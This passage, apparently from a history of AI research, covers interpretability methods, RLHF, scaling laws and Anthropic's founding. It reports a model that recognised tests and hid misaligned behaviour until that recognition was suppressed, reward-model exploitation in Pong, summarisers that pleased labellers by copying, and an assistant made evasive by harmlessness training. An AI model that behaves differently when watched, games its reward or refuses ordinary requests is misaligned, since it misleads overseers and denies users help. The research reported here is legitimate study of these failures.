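In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used an autoencoder to divide the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into about 4,000 features. Some features responded to Arabic script or DNA sequences, and people found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million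 features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at a very high strength, Claude described itself as the bridge.

The bridge experiment is good evidence that this feature affected the model's behaviour. The largest autoencoder's total of 34 million features is less impressive, because about 65 per cent of them never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

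### Circuit tracing

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from one to another. In March 2025 Anthropic returned to circuits with *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, and a companion paper that applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a transcoder, which imitates what a model's ordinary neurons compute, whereas the related sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations. The transcoder's features are easier for people to interpret than the neurons. The version for Haiku had 30 million features across all the model's layers.

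The researchers could then draw a graph for a single prompt. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". Like the car detector, this circuit builds its output from intermediate parts, in this case Texas.

Each link in the graph is an activation multiplied by a weight. Olah's similar formula of 2018 was unreliable where the network was not linear, but circuit tracing holds the attention patterns fixed for the prompt, which makes the direct links between features linear. Because the patterns are fixed, the graph does not explain why the attention heads moved the information they did. The researchers estimated that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

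### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, trained in interpretability at Anthropic, where he was the second author of its 2021 paper on Transformers. Part of the research programme that Olah had begun at Google returned there with him, in a very different form.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Nanda's team, tested whether autoencoder features were useful for a practical job, detecting prompts from users who intended harm. They compared them with a linear probe, which calculates

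*score* = *w* · *x* + *b*

from a model's activations *x* and classifies a prompt as harmful if the score is positive. Training on labelled prompts sets *w* and *b*. Kim, Wattenberg and their colleagues at Brain had used the same kind of simple classifier to find concept vectors in 2017.

The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and disguised their purpose in different ways. It expected autoencoders to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts because a classifier restricted to a few clear features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

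| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar prompts, clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations | Clearly worse than the first probe on unfamiliar prompts |

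Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The last row is the most informative because the simple probe is the same and only its input differs. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered for recognising harm.

The team said that one task was not enough to make it change direction, but other researchers were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that autoencoder features did not outperform simpler methods across a range of classification tasks. The two studies are not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) came from outside that group. Their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, has a title that recalls the 2018 test of saliency maps by Google's residents. It tested four autoencoder designs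 on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

That finding undermines the measure researchers had largely used to compare autoencoders, which was how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. A design could apparently do well on this measure while missing most of what it was meant to find.

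### The turn to practical goals and the replies

In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that he no longer expected interpretability researchers to fully reverse-engineer AI models. Around the start of December his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this was no longer its main goal. It would choose problems that mattered for making AGI safe and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are practical tests that a method can pass or fail. The team thought it had learned little about the value of autoencoders in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, because it had been improving scores that nobody knew how to interpret.

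Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, took a favourite example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector linked to that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. Nanda concluded that this simple intervention had worked better than more complex methods.

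In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues offered the best defence of sparse autoencoders. They accepted that the method may be poor at acting on concepts people already know, but argued that it is good at finding ones nobody thought to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect what somebody has already named. Google DeepMind's experience partly supports this. Smith and colleagues used autoencoder features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, and they corrected the data before the main test. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose such flaws too. The defence therefore needs examples of discoveries that simpler methods would have missed.

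Other critics objected to the new standard itself. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes a scoreboard problem, in which interpretability methods have the extra task of explaining a model but compete with methods that explain nothing, so the ones that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they produce any understanding. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that nobody could have predicted the use of Newton's or Darwin's work, least of all within ten years. Another commenter, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, welcomed the change and thought the outcome had been foreseeable. He blamed the research community for deferring too much to Olah.

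I find the case for proxy tasks stronger for autoencoders than for interpretability as a whole. Supporters of autoencoders had promised a generally useful list of a model's concepts, and detecting harmful intent is a fair test of that promise. But induction heads were a discovery about how models work, and a test of classification accuracy would not have shown their value. Google DeepMind argued that more researchers should take the practical approach, not that ambitious work should stop.

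### The workspace paper of 2026

Anthropic's next large result relied mainly on a simpler tool. On 6 July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activations into words that the model is disposed to say later. It begins with the average

*J* = mean(∂*h*_final/∂*h*)

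where *h* is the activation at some layer and *h*_final is the activation at the end of the model, at the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts. They then multiplied *Jh* by the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for words.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. If an activation raises the score for "rugby" by 4 in one prompt and lowers it by 4 in another, its average effect is 0. If it raises the score by 4 in one prompt and by 2 in the other, the average is 3, and "rugby" will rank high in the readout.

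Olah's 2018 formula also used such slopes, but the paper presents the Jacobian lens as a refinement of the logit lens, which the LessWrong user Nostalgebraist developed. The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one, and its readings become hard to interpret in earlier layers.

At any moment, only a small number of these word directions were strongly active. The researchers used the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions could express. It accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations, yet it had a disproportionate effect on what Claude could report. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude answered. When the researchers swapped the soccer and rugby components, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

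They repeated this across 14 categories to find out which part of a concept mattered. Swapping the J-space part put the new answer among the model's five most likely words in 59 per cent of trials, although that part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the concept's variation. Swapping the rest of the concept did so in 5 per cent of trials, and this effect fell to zero when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

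The paper concedes that some of this follows from the definition, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. A more persuasive example is a test in which the researchers had Claude copy out a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the text Claude was copying.

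The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace shared by many other processes. Gurnee and colleagues claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) disclose in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they discussed the work with Lindsey in May and June, while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is well informed, but it is not an independent check of the experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that people outside Anthropic can use the lens, but not that the wider claims hold for other models.

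The lens handles only single-token concepts unless researchers extend it, and its readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. It is still useful in safety testing. During evaluations, words such as "fake" sometimes appeared in the readings, and removing those representations could reveal bad behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed.

### Who carried the work from Google to Anthropic

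The table lists the authors of each paper who had also written one of Brain's interpretability papers.

| Paper | Organisation | Authors from Brain's interpretability papers |
|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* (2020) | OpenAI | Olah, Schubert, Carter |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) | Anthropic | Olah |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | Anthropic | Olah, Wattenberg |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) | Anthropic | Olah, Carter |
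| *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) | Anthropic | Olah, Carter |
| *Circuit Tracing* (2025) | Anthropic | Olah, Carter |
| *Verbalizable Representations* (2026) | Anthropic | None |

Olah and Carter therefore did interpretability research at all three organisations. Carter's name is missing from Anthropic's first papers, so in 2021 Olah was the only direct connection. He was one of 25 authors, but according to the credits he developed the basic ideas of the framework, discovered induction heads and drafted the article. His co-authors Amodei and Brown had also worked at all three organisations, but neither had specialised in interpretability at Google or OpenAI.

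Wattenberg contributed to the superposition paper without having followed Olah through OpenAI.

By 2026 Anthropic no longer needed people from Brain to write such papers. Liang's (2026) slide summary of the workspace paper lists 16 authors, none of whom co-wrote *Zoom In* or the 2021 paper. One of the 16 is Subhash Kantamneni, whose negative results on sparse autoencoders had helped persuade Google DeepMind to pursue other approaches.

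## Human feedback and scaling at OpenAI

Anthropic's founders later relied on two other lines of research that developed mainly at OpenAI, after Amodei had left Google. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. The other is the study of scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Google's largest contribution to both was the Transformer.

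### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and nobody knows how to write one for a task such as Zaremba's scrambled eggs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues relied instead on people's ability to recognise good behaviour. Almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one, even if they can't demonstrate the task.

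In their method, a program acts in a game or simulation and learns to raise the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model. Other software cuts the program's behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and shows them in pairs to a person, who chooses between them. The reward model keeps adjusting its predictions to fit those choices.

Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips. The researchers assumed that a person would prefer the first with probability

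*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

and trained the reward model to reduce

*loss* = −∑ [*μ*₁ log *P* + *μ*₂ log(1 − *P*)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, *μ*₁ is 1 and *μ*₂ is 0. If the person chose the second, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are ½. With predicted rewards of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, *P* is 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second. In the second case, training reduces the gap between the two rewards. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

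People sometimes click on the wrong clip. If the model predicted a gap of 10 between two clips, one careless click would produce a loss of 10, enough to distort what it had learned from many sensible answers. The researchers therefore assumed that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time. This keeps *P* from exceeding 0.95 and limits the loss from any single click to about 3.

### The backflip and other experiments

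The best-known result is a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Nobody had a formula that rewarded backflips. After the researchers themselves made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the movement. The evidence of success is a video rather than a score.

For a more objective test, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a score and hid it from the program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced results almost as good as training on the real score. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were more mixed. The program never passed the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a standard program trained on the score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it had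 passed any.

The method also had a fault that Amodei and his co-authors had described in 2016. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the program learned to exploit gaps in the reward model. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which made the rallies endless. New comparisons during training largely prevented this, so people had to keep watching the program as it changed.

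Human judgement was nevertheless cheap. The researchers estimated that an Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did. This made the method a practical form of scalable oversight, at least for behaviour that a person can judge in two seconds.

None of the six authors gave Google Brain as an affiliation. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Tom Brown gave only a private email address. Other researchers had already tried the basic idea on much simpler tasks. In 2012, Riad Akrour and colleagues learned rewards from people's preferences, and Aaron Wilson and colleagues compared short clips. The 2017 team claimed to have made the approach work with deep networks at a reasonable cost. Brain's direct contribution was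 TensorFlow, which the team used to write its program.

### The Transformer and GPT-2

In June 2017, the same month as the human feedback paper, eight researchers, most of them at Google Brain or Google Research, introduced the Transformer in "Attention Is All You Need", a paper on translation. An LSTM like those in Sutskever's translation system processes a sentence one word at a time, in order. A Transformer's attention heads let it process a whole passage at once during training, which suits GPUs because they do many calculations in parallel.

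OpenAI used this design for its GPT models, which learn to predict the next token of a text. GPT-2, released in 2019, had up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the only quality check was that a link had earned at least three points of "karma" from other users.

In the conversation published by Anthropic, one founder recalls using GPT-2 in an English airport to write fake news articles, then messaging Amodei that it worked and might have huge policy implications. OpenAI feared misuse, so it released GPT-2 in stages and at first withheld the largest version. The same founder calls the release the first "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" the group did together.

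### Human feedback on language models

A reward for good writing is at least as hard to define as one for scrambled eggs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the 2017 method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. A person read the beginning of a text and chose the best of four continuations. The team fitted a reward model to the choices, then trained GPT-2 to raise

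*score* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *r* is the predicted reward for a continuation, *π* is the probability that the model now gives it, and *ρ* is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it. *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the original. If *β* is 0.1 and a continuation has become 20 times more probable, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3. Without a penalty, the model could start producing incoherent text that the reward model happened to score highly.

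For continuations with a positive tone or vivid physical description, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train the model. People preferred its text to the original model's in roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases, and using 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference.

Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which reproduced whole sentences and skipped irrelevant openings. The labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some labellers may even have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing among four summaries of Reddit posts, the labellers agreed with the researchers only 46 per cent of the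 time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would have produced agreement 25 per cent of the time.

In the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave as much attention to their labellers as to the model. They trained the labellers in detail, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work throughout. When comparing pairs of summaries, the labellers now agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement.

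The team used models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those the original posters had written 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries about 65 per cent of the time. It also summarised news articles almost as well as people had, though all its feedback had concerned Reddit posts.

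Both teams gave safety as a reason for the work. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that a summariser that makes up facts does little harm and is easy to catch, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems would probably be subtler and more dangerous. Three members of the 2019 team, Amodei, Brown and Geoffrey Irving, had worked at Brain, but the team was extending a method from OpenAI and DeepMind, and none of the three is known to have worked on it at Brain.

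### Speech recognition at Baidu

Amodei's interest in scale began before he joined Google. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), the paper on Baidu's speech recogniser, includes an experiment in which the team trained the same network on random samples of its data.

| Hours of speech | Words wrong, ordinary recordings | Words wrong, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
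| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

The Baidu team described this as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data cuts errors by the same proportion, about 40 per cent. That fits the second increase, but the first increase cut errors by more than half. The network had a fixed size, so it may have been running out of capacity. Larger networks did better. Increasing one design from 18 million to 100 million parameters reduced the error rate on ordinary recordings from 10.6 to 7.8 per cent.

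The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so Amodei's name coming first doesn't indicate who had the idea. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that he had not measured the effects of scale precisely and had at first wondered whether the pattern held only for speech. The results of GPT-1 convinced him that it was general, and he thinks Sutskever may have reached a similar view before him.

Precise measurement came from the colleagues he had left behind. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, spent about 50 years of GPU time training networks on larger and larger samples of data. One of the authors was Greg Diamos, who had urged Baidu to hire Amodei. They found that error followed

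*error* = *α* · *m*^*β*

where *m* is the amount of data, *α* is a constant for each task and *β* is a negative number that determines how fast the error falls. Theory had predicted a *β* of −0.5 or −1. The measured values were much closer to zero, so progress was steady but expensive.

| Task | *β* | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% |
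| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| Naming the object in a picture | −0.309 | 51% |

The tasks use different measures of error, so the table does not show that language is harder than speech. More surprisingly, changing a network's design altered *α* but hardly affected *β*. Two quite different designs for predicting words improved at almost exactly the same rate. Hestness and colleagues, who had not used a Transformer, concluded that inventing better designs was an unreliable way to make progress and that a company could more safely invest in data and computers.

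### The scaling law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for Transformers at OpenAI. They measured a model's loss *L*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With plenty of data and training, the loss depended on the number of parameters *N* as

*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

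Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84, which cuts it by about 16 per cent. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5 per cent, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The last column below shows the loss as a typical probability for the right token, *e*^−*L*.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
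|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.37 | 3% |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 6% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. Loss followed similar laws for data and computing power. The shape of the network mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

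LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, where there was more context to use. Google's design therefore mattered to the results, even though Baidu had found power laws without it. OpenAI used a version of the Transformer that predicts each token only from the ones before it, which had appeared in a 2018 Google paper. For models above a billion parameters, the team used Adafactor, a training method from Google that needs less memory.

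Kaplan and colleagues then concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of computing power was to train a very large model and stop well before it had finished improving. As computing power *C* grew, the best model size grew as *C*^0.73 and the data only as *C*^0.27. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Baidu's results had instead suggested that data needed to grow faster than model size. By its figures for word prediction, a model ten times larger needed about 28 times the data, while Kaplan's team thought about 5.5 times was enough to keep the larger model from merely memorising its examples.

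They acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the law and that their formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, so at least one had to fail by that size. Amodei has since suggested an explanation, which he calls pure speculation, that language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, and that each increase in size may let a network learn a little more of the tail.

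Kaplan, who was at both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, led the research with Sam McCandlish, another future founder of Anthropic. Brown helped write the fast version of the Transformer that the team used, and Amodei gave guidance throughout.

### GPT-3 and the Chinchilla correction

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. By Kaplan's formula, that increase should cut the loss by about 30 per cent. The practical change seemed much greater, because GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Kaplan's team had warned that a smooth fall in the loss might hide such jumps in ability.

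In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the advice to favour size over data was wrong. They found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of computing power (*C*^0.5). With 100 times the computing power, Kaplan's rule gives a model 29 times larger and 3.5 times the data, while the new rule gives ten times as much of each. To test the new rule, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model four times larger trained on far less text with about the same computing power.

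The correction did not change the main idea, since the loss still fell predictably with scale. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) is about the disagreement between the two results. The disagreement probably arose partly because Kaplan's team left the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, out of its parameter counts. The omission hardly matters for a large model, because the table adds only about 5 per cent to a network with 48 layers of width 1,600. But a network with two layers of width 128 has about 393,000 parameters by Kaplan's count and another 6.4 million in its table. A trend fitted partly to such small models can give wrong predictions for large ones.

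### Scaling as safety research

Anthropic's founders say they did this work for the sake of safety. In the conversation published by Anthropic, one says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models were not capable enough for it. Another adds that the scaling research took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team believed that people would not take it or the safety problem seriously unless it forecast AI's progress.

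The papers partly support the first claim. The 2019 team called reward learning for language a key to making reinforcement learning safe, and the 2020 team found that human feedback worked better on a larger model. But the 2020 team's summaries came from models with at most 6.7 billion parameters. GPT-3 was 26 times that size, so RLHF as OpenAI then practised it did not need a model as large as GPT-3. The founders may have had harder tasks in mind. Even so, "the whole reason" is probably too strong for a project that could also give OpenAI a scientific and commercial lead.

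The forecasting claim is plausible, though the scaling paper's introduction and discussion give scientific and practical reasons for the work and do not mention safety. The forecast was also of limited use for safety, because researchers could use it to predict a larger model's loss but not whether that model could write convincing propaganda or help someone attack a computer network.

OpenAI was late to take everyday precautions against misuse. One founder, who had run trust and safety teams at Stripe, recalls asking her colleagues after GPT-3 whether they had heard of trust and safety. These teams deal with fraud and abuse by a product's users, which was a more immediate danger in 2020 than a model with goals of its own.

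### Whether the work sped up the race

One objection is that this research accelerated the race it was meant to make safe. The scaling law let a company estimate how much a model's loss would fall before spending ten times more on it. GPT-3 then showed that a lower loss brought abilities people would pay for. Human feedback made language models easier to use, and OpenAI relied on it for ChatGPT, which started a rush of investment in late 2022. On this view, a safety team removed two of the main obstacles to building larger models: doubt about the returns and the difficulty of getting the models to do what users wanted.

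One reply is that others would have reached the same results anyway. Baidu had published power laws for four kinds of task more than two years earlier and had drawn the commercial conclusion. Kaplan's team also acknowledged another group that had arrived at similar predictions at about the same time. This is a good defence of publishing the formula, which would probably have appeared within a year or two, but a weaker defence of GPT-3, because a successful model is more persuasive than a graph and few organisations in 2020 had both the money and the conviction to build one.

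The founders' other defence is that safety researchers need capable models to study. The smart copiers are evidence for this, since they revealed a weakness in human feedback that nobody would have found by training a simulated robot to do backflips. It is harder to say how much capability this justifies, because the same argument could be made for every larger model.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company does something responsible and its competitors copy it to avoid looking worse. His example is interpretability, which Anthropic funded for three or four years without any commercial use for it before other companies took it up. But competitors copy whatever seems to work, and they copied large language models much faster than interpretability.

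Forecasting is the hardest part of the work to defend against the objection. The team wanted its forecasts to make people take powerful AI seriously, so it had to publish them and make them convincing. But a forecast that convinces officials to worry about the next model can also convince investors to fund it. In late 2024 Amodei estimated that the leading companies were working at a scale of about $1 billion, and he expected them to be trying to build $100 billion computing clusters by 2027.

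## Anthropic's founders and the origins of their agenda

In December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Dario and Daniela Amodei left the company with five colleagues. They launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express. All seven had worked on GPT-3 or related research, and three had previously worked at Google Brain.

### Leaving OpenAI

While starting the company, the founders met in back gardens, masked and six feet apart, because few people were yet eligible for a Covid vaccine. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed closely about AI and its safety. Her brother Dario described the bet as "scaling plus safety". He thought that larger models were coming and that safety researchers should work on them. The group had already been pursuing this approach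 inside OpenAI, but he wanted an organisation that made all its strategic decisions with the bet in mind.

The founders spoke more sharply in the later conversation published by Anthropic. One of them, apparently Dario, said that if a researcher does not set up the company himself, it will repeat the mistakes that had alienated him from the technology industry. Another recalled that by 2020 they could see where GPT-3 and the scaling laws were leading, and feared a "point of no return" after which they could no longer influence events. Daniela said they could not continue their work where they were.

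One of Anthropic's founders had joined OpenAI because it was a non-profit where he could concentrate on safety. He was reluctant to leave, and unsure that another AI laboratory would be good for the world. After the founders left, he argued for a long time that they should set up a non-profit and do only safety research. He lost that argument because large models are expensive. The founders chose to make Anthropic a public benefit corporation, which, as Financial Express explains, is a business whose managers must weigh wider public interests alongside financial returns.

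OpenAI's announcement in December 2020 was friendly. The company wrote that Amodei had always shared its goal of responsible AI, and that the new project would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Altman said he looked forward to working with the group. Companies seldom mention quarrels in such announcements, so the absence of one here is weak evidence that there was none. The prediction about products held until Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, more than two years later.

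Later accounts disagree about what the quarrel was about. Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* attributes it to a disagreement between Amodei and Altman over the dangers of AI's growth. Brockman traced it to the argument at the Delano Avenue house about how much to tell the public. A popular explanation is that the founders disliked OpenAI's turn to business, especially Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. Amodei denied this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, pointing out that he had helped commercialise GPT-3. He said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could go and carry out your own.

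His denial fits his decision to start a business next. But he was already running a company with products to sell when he made it, so he had reason not to sound hostile to commerce. The dispute over becoming a non-profit shows that at least one of the seven did mind. Perhaps the founders left for somewhat different reasons and agreed mainly on whom they wanted to leave with.

### Seven founders or eight

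Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, refers to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders". International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* names those five.

| Founder | At OpenAI | At Google |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2016 to 2020; vice president of research | Staff at Brain, 2015 to 2016 |
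| Daniela Amodei | From 2018; vice president of safety and policy | None known |
| Tom Brown | Among the first 20 employees; returned in 2018 and led GPT-3's engineering | Staff at Brain between his two periods at OpenAI |
| Jack Clark | From 2016; policy director | None known |
| Jared Kaplan | Research consultant while a physics professor | None known |
| Sam McCandlish | Led the scaling research with Kaplan | None known |
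| Chris Olah | 2018 to 2020; led interpretability | Brain for about four years, at first as an intern |

Three of Anthropic's seven founders were Brain alumni, and all seven had worked at OpenAI. Of the three, only Olah spent longer at Brain than at OpenAI. Amodei was at Brain for probably less than a year and at OpenAI for four and a half years, and Brown worked at Google briefly between periods at OpenAI.

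Mint reports that Olah spent three years at Brain, which may leave out his internship. It also reports that Brown worked at Google DeepMind, which must be a mistake, since Olah recalls working with Brown at Brain and Google DeepMind did not exist until 2023.

Some sources count an eighth founder, Benjamin Mann, an engineer who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and moved from OpenAI to Anthropic at about the same time. Interviewers often introduce him as a co-founder, but he did not take part in the founders' recorded conversation and is not a member of the company through which the seven will vote their special share. In March 2022, Daniela Amodei was already counting seven people who "moved over together", so Anthropic did not settle on that number for its stock market listing. "Co-founder" has no fixed legal meaning, and people who count eight are probably extending the title to a very early colleague.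 Mann is not known to have worked at Brain, so including him would lower the share of founders who had worked there from three in seven to three in eight.

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company that owns a single share, although a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Their own holdings are almost equal. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* lists Brown first with 244 million shares and McCandlish last with about 231 million. The founders were evidently partners, and their shareholdings don't show whose ideas mattered most.

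### The plan in 2021

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its announcement, the company promised research on making large models more reliable, on tools for interpreting them, and on ways to use human feedback in building them.

Daniela Amodei later described capabilities as the "central pillar" of the work, with safety research wound around it like a helix. Anthropic would train a large language model, and separate groups would then examine its internal workings, train it on people's judgements, study its effects on society, and measure how its properties changed with size.

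Dario Amodei compared a newly trained model to a computing cluster or an office, something an organisation needs whatever its goals. He thought the interesting questions were about what researchers did with the model afterwards. The comparison is a little too convenient, because a successful language model, unlike an office, gives competitors a reason to build a bigger one.

He had a better argument for studying models of different sizes, which was that a smooth fall in a model's average error can hide sudden jumps in ability. In his example, a model with 5 billion parameters always failed to add two- or three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got 70 or 80 per cent of the sums right. A dangerous ability might arrive in the same way, and a laboratory with only small models would not see it coming.

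Dario and Daniela Amodei named six earlier projects by members of the team. DeepDream and the Concrete Problems paper came from Brain. GPT-3, the scaling laws and the work on multimodal neurons, which respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words, came from OpenAI. The sixth, learning from human preferences, came from OpenAI and DeepMind together. The list was conversational, but it is how the founders themselves described their background a year after they started.

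### Constitutional AI

One of Anthropic's first big research ideas was to write down how a language model should behave and have the model train itself on the document. A founder remembers Kaplan saying they would just write a constitution and it would change all of the model's behaviour. The idea sounded "incredibly crazy at the time". Anthropic published the method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022.

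It addressed a weakness in the company's earlier work. Anthropic had trained an assistant on people's comparisons of its answers, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The assistant learned that refusing was usually safe, and became evasive. The training also required tens of thousands of human judgements, and people had to read unpleasant material to make the ones about harm.

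Training with a constitution has two stages. In the first, researchers ask the model a question that invites a harmful answer, such as how to get into a neighbour's wi-fi, and it answers. They then show it a principle from the constitution and ask it to criticise its answer by that principle and rewrite it. After repeating this many times, they train the model on the rewritten answers.

The second stage resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that a model judges the answers. The model is given a principle and two answers, and chooses the better answer as if in a multiple-choice exam. The founders say their first versions were quite complicated, and that they kept simplifying until the method relied on little more than language models being good at such exams.

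In the human version, the judgement *μ*₁ is 1 if a person prefers the first answer and 0 if the person prefers the second. Here it comes from the probabilities that the judging model gives to the letters A and B:

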